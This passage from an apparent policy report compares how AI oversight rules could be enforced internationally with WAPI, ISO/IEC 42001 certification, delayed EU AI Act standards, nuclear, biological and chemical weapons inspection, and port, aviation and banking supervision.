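This suggests that a government determined to keep a strict AI oversight rule could probably do so despite a weaker international standard, by accepting trade penalties. Trade law offers much less help against a lax country. A government with no oversight rule creates no barrier to trade, so other countries cannot retaliate against it at the WTO for letting its developers run unsupervised models. Also, the agreement on technical barriers covers only goods, and many AI systems reach foreign customers as online services.

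### WAPI and industrial policy

China's wireless standard, WAPI, shows how a government can make a connection standard a condition of selling in its market. In 2003 China announced that all wireless networking equipment sold there would have to use WAPI for security. The security rationale had some merit, because early Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break. But WAPI relied on a secret algorithm that the government had given to only a few Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them, which could mean showing their designs to a competitor.

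Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply with the WAPI requirement, and the US government protested at cabinet level. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. It then tried to make WAPI an international standard, but in 2006 the national bodies in ISO and the IEC chose an American-developed alternative.

Around 2009, Chinese regulators began approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi on condition that they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhones in China had no Wi-Fi, but later models had both Wi-Fi and WAPI. WAPI spread to foreign phones because China controlled access to a large market. Most other countries had no reason to use it, since Wi-Fi already connected their devices.

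A national AI oversight standard could serve industrial policy in the same way. If a government required every foreign developer to have its shutdown system certified by a domestic laboratory, the rule might improve safety, but it could also let local competitors examine the model. Developers would struggle to tell which purpose mattered more, so even an honest inspection scheme could meet the same resistance as WAPI.

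### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside firm can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. Certificates usually last three years, with smaller audits in between.

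Schiff distinguishes process standards from outcome standards, and classes ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary standard for organisational processes. An auditor can verify a process fairly easily, but companies can reduce it to ticking boxes. An outcome standard would set a result to achieve, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch. *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* (White, 2026) reports that Luis Aranda of the OECD complained at a 2026 conference on AI standards that standards describe what good looks like without explaining how to measure it.

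Suppose the start-up behind the German college's admissions agent had a certificate. A customer could reasonably conclude that someone at the start-up was responsible for AI risks, that the company had considered what might go wrong for applicants, and that an outsider had checked its records. But the auditor would not normally test whether a clerk would notice a misread applicant's certificate or whether the stop button worked quickly enough, so the customer could not conclude either. The start-up also chooses which parts of its business its own certificate covers, and the certificate would not cover the college's staff.

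Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the auditing firm that Desai runs. The break-in that Anthropic took about seven months to notice happened a year later. A certified company can still make serious mistakes, so the break-in does not mean that the audit was careless. But customers who treat the certificate as proof of effective oversight are relying on it too much.

Companies have a commercial reason to get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, since large customers increasingly ask suppliers for evidence of good AI management. The standard may therefore spread without any law. However, the commercial benefit comes from having the certificate, and a company that caught twice as many of its models' errors would get the same one.

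### Europe's late standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. The Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives. Once the Commission has reviewed one of the new standards and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

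JTC 21, the joint committee responsible, missed its first deadline of April 2025. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging was due to go out for consultation by February 2025 but went out only in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to let urgent drafts skip the final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary, and said that comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version.

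Consensus is hard to reach quickly, particularly on a subject as contested as AI and fundamental rights. But the delay also shows a weakness in relying on voluntary standards to complete a law. The delay helped postpone the high-risk duties, so a committee drawn largely from industry in effect influenced when the law would apply to industry. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but a company that disliked the Act would have had little reason to hurry.

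The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers a provider's quality management system, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October. Most of the other standards for the Act are still drafts. The table includes both international and European standards, and its information on the status of the European ones comes mainly from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

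| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Published December 2023; open to certification |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published 2024 as a technical specification |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | In development in 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026; harmonised since October 2026 |
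| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation ended 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation ended 20 August 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation ended 30 July 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; data quality | Consultations planned for September 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Awaiting a new vote after consultation, as of July 2026 |
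| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Consultation ended 16 July 2026 |

None of the European drafts in the Danish list has human oversight in its title. The committee originally planned to cover oversight and logging in the same document, but the stated scope of the draft that went out for consultation in 2026 is logging only. Logs would help an investigator reconstruct what an overseer did, but they would not establish what "effective" oversight means under Article 14.

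The timetable is tight even for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long to get there, companies will have roughly three months to use it before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If no harmonised standard on oversight arrives by then, providers will have to make their own case that they comply with Article 14. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver.

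## How well has inspection enforced weapons treaties?

A state that secretly keeps a banned weapon can gain much more than a company that ignores a plug standard, so governments have backed some weapons treaties with inspectors. Inspectors have missed whole weapons programmes. They have also caught violators that other governments then failed to stop, and better inspection cannot fix that problem.

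The table compares the three main treaties, with the years in which they opened for signature.

| Treaty | What inspectors may see | What they count | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Declared nuclear sites, and more in states that accept an extra protocol | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing, because it has no inspectors | Nothing | A complaint to the Security Council |
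| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants, and any other site if a member demands it | Munitions, weapons factories and tonnes of listed chemicals | Loss of treaty rights, and referral to the UN |

### Accounting for plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Those members may still run nuclear power stations, which use or produce material that could go into a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that they do not divert this material to weapons. The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI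 Treaties*).

Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the site's records and their own measurements. For each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 50 kg and ends with 88 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements could be wrong.

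The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The table combines figures from the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals in its 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
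|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in other unused forms | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals can allow more time in states where the agency has found no sign of hidden activity. Even the standard goals may allow too much, since a state could turn stolen metal into weapon components weeks before the one-month deadline.

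Measurement error is a bigger problem at large plants. The IAEA's 2001 glossary limits false alarms to 5 percent and treats a 90 percent chance of detection as high. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 8 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors must ignore any gap below 1.645 × 8 ≈ 13.2 kg to keep false alarms to 5 percent. A state that diverted 8 kg would then have only a 26 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require cutting the standard error to 8 / (1.645 + 1.282) ≈ 2.7 kg. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and surprise visits.

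The agency publishes its goals, so critics can calculate where those goals are too weak, which they cannot do with Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research complex that inspectors had been visiting for years. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, notes that the discovery depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

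Material accounting can reveal only a loss from stocks that inspectors know about, so better measurements would not have exposed the programme. In 1993 the agency began reforms that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities, including some buildings that contain no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

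Baker found that the IAEA's older inspection system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the version with the Additional Protocol had no known major failures. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under the stronger system, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government that plans to build a bomb can decline it, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

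### North Korea leaves, and Iran shuts inspectors out

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and declared its plutonium in 1992. Inspectors' samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused to let the inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA reported it to the Security Council, which merely urged it to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice if they believe that extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests.

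North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy. The Council then imposed sanctions and later tightened them, but North Korea kept its weapons.

Inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's uranium until June 2025. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the UN nuclear agency puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, though he did not say that Iran had built one.

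On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

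Inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. By then the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to go no more than one month without checking such material. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but never did, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

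Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that military strikes have made safe access impossible. The danger is real, since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. But safety does not explain why Iran has also withheld information. Four Western governments complained in September that Iran had told the agency nothing about any of its declared facilities or material during the latest reporting period, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

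The IAEA's board gave Iran time to cooperate before reporting it to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by a vote of 23 to 3. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any penalty, so action is unlikely, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The previous referral, in 2006, did lead to sanctions, but inspectors still had a role then. The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants but left nobody outside Iran able to verify where the uranium is. Other states may now hesitate to tell inspectors where their sensitive sites are.

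### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ and toxin weapons but permits work on the same organisms for peaceful and protective purposes, such as developing vaccines. It took effect in 1975 without inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

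The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded soon after the Soviet Union signed. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a study which found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged it. Western governments had pressed Moscow privately but never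 took a formal complaint to the Security Council.

Inspectors might have struggled to prove a violation even with access. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a state can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no similar threshold exists for biological agents.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The Bush administration argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

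The administration argued with good reason that inspectors could easily miss a hidden laboratory. An inspection system can still deter cheating without catching everyone, as in the example of Alder and Birch. It was harder to judge whether the protocol would have caught enough cheats to do so, and whether a clean report would have given a violator undeserved credibility. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

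### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most intrusive inspection rules of the three treaties. Members must declare their weapons, the factories that made them and the commercial plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit these sites and monitor the destruction of weapons.

By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012, but this is still a remarkable result for a disarmament treaty. It helped that many of the weapons were old and dangerous to store, and that the chemical industry had supported the treaty.

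Those figures cover only what states declared. For undeclared sites, the treaty provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then try to address the suspicion in some other way.

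Through 2025, no member had ever demanded a challenge inspection, and even a strong inspection power does little if members are reluctant to use it. Governments may have worried that others would retaliate with demands of their own, or that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals shipped out of Syria in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. But inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the start. They identified 26 problems with it and had resolved only seven by May 2026.

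Syria kept using chemical weapons. Its forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017 and Douma with chlorine a year later. The United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). International investigators blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack in October 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate the following month. OPCW members then created a team within the organisation to identify attackers, and in April 2021 they suspended some of Syria's treaty rights, including its vote.

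Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let them visit undeclared sites and handed over thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reports that in May 2026 they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information on over 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons activities. By September, it had confirmed that at least 42 bombs had been destroyed, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

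The inspectors' suspicions had been right for twelve years, but they could not prove the full extent of the deception until the government changed.

### When others know and do not act

The cases failed at different points.

| Case | What outsiders knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Inspectors missed the secret enrichment programme | Inspectors dismantled it after Iraq lost a war over Kuwait |
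| Soviet biological weapons | The United States had suspicions; a defector supplied details in 1989 | Private pressure, but no formal complaint |
| North Korea | Inspectors found a discrepancy in 1992 | A deal in 1994; sanctions from 2006 |
| Syria | Investigators established that it had used chemical weapons; inspectors suspected hidden stocks | Airstrikes, then suspension of treaty rights |
| Iran since June 2025 | Everyone knows that it refuses access, but not where its uranium is | A report to the Security Council after 15 months |

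In Iraq before 1991, inspectors mainly failed to detect violations, while in North Korea governments mainly failed to respond to them. Both failures occurred in Syria, where inspectors could not find the hidden weapons and governments did not stop attacks that investigators had confirmed.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, write that an arms control agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". That leaves out half the problem. The condition for a lasting agreement between Alder and Birch assumed that cooperation always ended after detection. If the other side responds to a detected breach only with probability r, the condition becomes:

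(R − P)dqr ≥ (T − R)(1 − d)

With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, the chance of detecting a breach (q) times the chance that others respond to a detected breach (r) must be at least 0.25. If others respond to only half of the breaches they detect, the required chance of detection doubles from 25 to 50 percent. If they respond to only one in five, even detecting every breach is not enough. Spending more on inspectors would then achieve little unless governments also became more willing to act.

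Friendly states can lower r by shielding a violator, as Russia did with Syria. If an AI agreement relied on the Security Council for penalties, the United States and China could veto penalties against themselves.

### What AI inspectors could count

Several researchers have asked whether AI could be inspected in a similar way. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compared 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing systems. It reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, while the OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors.

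The most promising similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that both depend on specialised physical inputs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that very few companies can make, running in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Baker argues that inspectors could treat these chips somewhat like uranium. States have already accepted comparable intrusions. Nearly all disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

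Baker's optimism depends on researchers first finding affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could later expand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out in reply to critics that the IAEA also began modestly, with rules for research reactors and small power reactors. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is advancing much faster.

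Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools individually. She rates a public database of news, research and company announcements about AI as highly feasible, because nobody needs a developer's permission to build one. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest match to nuclear accounting, gets a low rating because no organisation has the power to demand it. The easiest tools therefore depend least on access, and they would also be the least likely to expose a secret project.

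### Where the comparison fails

Even a complete inventory of chips would leave out much of what matters, including what AI systems can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that there is nothing equivalent to count or measure for AI capabilities. Companies can test capabilities, but unlike the weight of a piece of plutonium, the results depend on which questions the tester asks and how hard the tester tries.

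Limits on computing power also become outdated. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, below both the Californian and the European thresholds. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep revising its limit, whereas the significant quantity used for plutonium does not fall in this way.

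Copying causes a more basic problem. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, whereas copying a model's weights removes nothing. In this respect a model is more like a bacterial culture, which anyone with a sample and fairly ordinary equipment can reproduce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. It adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

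AI also has the dual-use problem that made biological inspection difficult. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or one that finds security flaws, and a single model may do both jobs. An inspector who counted the chips would not know what they were used for.

AI developers also have commercial secrets to protect, and they could lose more than a chemical company would. An inspector who copied a frontier model's weights would have the product itself, rather than part of a production process that might help a competitor. The chemical treaty's rules on covering equipment and restricting access offer a partial solution. For example, inspectors could run approved tests on the company's own computers and leave with only the results. They would also need a way to confirm that the company had given them the right model, because it would control the machines that produced the evidence.

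A chip count could help verify that a country had not exceeded a limit on training, but it could not help verify that anyone in the data centre would notice a model misbehaving and be willing to stop it. Inspectors would still need interviews and planted tests inside the company to check that.

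## How have shipping, aviation, banking and ozone rules been enforced across borders?

A port can detain an unsafe foreign ship without approval from the UN Security Council or the ship's own government, so that government's powerful allies cannot veto the penalty. The United States and the EU have a similar power over foreign airlines, and members of the ozone treaty refuse to trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Bank regulators can only publish one another's failings, and the EU still has some of the rules that other regulators criticised in 2012.

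### Owners who choose their own regulator

Every merchant ship registers with a state and flies its flag. That state is mainly responsible for ensuring that the ship meets international safety rules, most of which come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. But many states register foreign-owned ships for a fee, so an owner who dislikes one state's rules can register in another. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. In 1922, for example, an American company moved two passenger liners to Panama's register, partly so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition.

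Greek companies own more shipping capacity than companies from any other country, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 45 percent of the world's capacity. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts 789 ships under the Greek flag and about 5,400 under Liberia's. This is large-scale regulatory arbitrage, and a registry that earns fees from every ship has a reason to be lenient.

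In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* attributes the accident to a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate training and weak safety management. Several European maritime authorities had just agreed to check working conditions on visiting ships, but after the spill the public wanted them to do much more. In January 1982 fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which also covered safety and pollution, according to the history published by the group of the same name.

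The agreement took effect that July and now has 27 members, including Canada and most of coastal Europe, with Russia suspended. It is an administrative arrangement between authorities rather than a treaty, but an EU directive makes port inspection compulsory for EU members.

### What happens when an inspector boards

An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition, then looks more closely if something seems wrong. The owner may get time to fix a minor fault, but a ship that is unsafe to sail must stay in port until the crew or a repair yard fixes it. Inspectors apply the international rules even to ships from states that never ratified them, so an owner can't avoid the rules in a European port by registering the ship in one of those states.

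At first, each country aimed to inspect 25 percent of the ships that visited its ports, according to Hansard's *Defective ships* (1984). High-risk ships are now due for inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships every two to three years. Since July 2003, member countries have also been able to ban a ship from all their ports.

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 ship inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 60 percent of them and detained ships in 688 cases, or 4.18 percent. They also banned 19 ships. Most bans over the past three years followed repeated detentions.

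Detention is expensive mainly because a ship in port earns nothing. RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* reports an average delay of 5.6 days worldwide in 2025. Suppose an owner could repair a ship's fire doors now for $50,000 or wait to see whether an inspector notices. If the ship earns $15,000 a day, a detention would cost $84,000 in lost income plus the repair, or $134,000 in total. Leaving aside bans and the risk of a fire, waiting costs less on average if the chance of detention is below 50,000/134,000, or about 37 percent. Inspecting one ship in four at random would not deter this owner, but concentrating inspections on suspicious ships might.

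### How the group ranks flags

The Paris MoU also grades flag states, using three years of inspections. A simple detention rate would be unfair to small registries, where two or three unlucky cases can change the result. The group therefore calculates how many detentions a flag could plausibly have if its true rate were 7 percent. For N inspections, the limits are:

0.07N ± [0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93)]

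A flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed the upper limit, on the White List if they are below the lower limit, and on the Grey List if they are in between. Tanzania had 205 inspections between 2023 and 2025, which gives limits of about 8 and 21 detentions. It had 59, so it is on the Black List. The latest lists contain 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags.

A place on the White List saves owners time, because only ships under white flags can qualify as low-risk. A registry that loses its place therefore becomes less attractive to shipowners. This may help explain why the big open registries now do fairly well. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are all on the White List. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries have at most one negative mark each out of a possible 19. The shipowners' association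 that compiles the table is not neutral, but its criteria include port inspection records.

A country can qualify for the White List even if its ships are detained more often than average. Panama's ships had a detention rate of 5.9 percent over the three years, compared with an average of about 4 percent, but Panama qualifies because the group compares its rate with a fixed 7 percent. The group plans to change its method in July 2027.

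Trends in detentions are also hard to interpret. In 2018 the Black List had 14 flags and the detention rate was 3.15 percent, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. Since then the Black List has shrunk while the detention rate has risen. The higher rate could mean that ships are in worse condition or that inspectors have become better at choosing which ones to board.

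### Do port inspections prevent accidents?

Several studies suggest that port inspections make ships safer. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found 63 percent fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop may be chance, because a ship inspected in unusually bad condition will often look better next time anyway. Fewer faults also may not mean fewer accidents. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, studied accidents directly and could measure an effect on very serious ones but not on the rest.

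In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values to estimate that an inspection prevents an average of $70,000 to $190,000 in losses, depending on the type of ship. The median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections probably account for most of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships, which supports focusing inspections on riskier ships.

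Inspectors boarded fewer ships during the pandemic, which provided a rough test of how much inspections help. *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry* (Knapp, 2020) estimated that the drop in inspections led to a 6 to 11 percent reduction in the losses prevented. The estimate comes from a model rather than a count of extra accidents.

Inspectors still miss many dangerous ships. According to researchers cited by TradeWinds, more than 70 percent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. The researchers think better predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

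### Ships that stay out of port

Port inspectors have no power over ships that pass by without calling at a port, and the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships do this along its members' coasts. Many of these ships belong to the "shadow fleet", which carries oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran. Some claim a flag they have no right to fly. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that the IMO listed 580 falsely flagged ships in August 2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025, and that analysts had identified 22 fraudulent registries.

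European governments have started boarding these ships at sea, which international law allows when a ship has no valid nationality. Authorities detained about 13 tankers in European waters in the first half of 2026. The number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to think tank figures reported in The Maritime Executive's *CREA*.

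Many owners responded by moving to a genuine Russian flag, which makes boarding legally much harder. France intercepted the tanker Boracay in September 2025, but by January it was sailing under the Russian flag with a new name.

A frontier model that a developer uses only in-house may escape market rules in much the same way.

### Auditing the states that supervise airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets safety standards, and each state supervises its own airlines. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well states do this. Its auditors ask a long list of questions, such as whether the state has enough qualified inspectors, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

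By January 2025, ICAO (2025) had audited 187 states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic. The average score in 2025 was 69 percent, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The weakest areas included fixing known safety problems and keeping enough qualified staff. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives a lower average, 56 percent, for accident investigation.

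ICAO publishes each state's score and can announce a "significant safety concern". According to ICAO's *USOAP Results*, this means that the state provides too little oversight, not necessarily that any particular airline is unsafe. ICAO cannot ground an airline or close a route.

The United States and the EU can each restrict foreign airlines based on their own judgements. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators. If the FAA puts a country in Category 2, that country's airlines can keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

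The EU's list is stricter because the EU can ban a single airline or all the airlines that a state supervises. It published its first common list in March 2006 after several crashes, including one in January 2004 that killed 148 people, most of them French tourists, on a flight from Egypt. Switzerland had banned the airline, Flash Airlines, before the crash, but the passengers had no easy way to know.

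These measures seem to get governments' attention, though corrections can be slow. The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, began to readmit them in 2009 and lifted the last bans in 2018.

Thailand received three different verdicts on the same aviation safety weaknesses. ICAO announced a significant safety concern in June 2015 and withdrew it in October 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December 2015 and did not restore it until April 2025, while the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline. Separate assessments protect travellers if one assessor is too lenient, but they leave a government unsure what it has to fix.

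Nigeria improved without a recent ban from either. Its ICAO score rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). ICAO had sent a team to check the corrections on site, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), so the new score was not based only on the government's claims.

It is harder to show that audits and restrictions prevent crashes. Flying has become much safer since the 1990s, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved. A good audit score also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will catch unsafe aircraft. The FAA, which grades other regulators, approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators that rely on a developer's own tests could make a similar mistake.

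### Publishing grades for bank rules

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, so that they can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so a country that requires less of it can give its banks an advantage over foreign rivals. Since 1974 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has tried to agree on common minimum rules. It has no legal authority, so each member has to put the rules into its own law.

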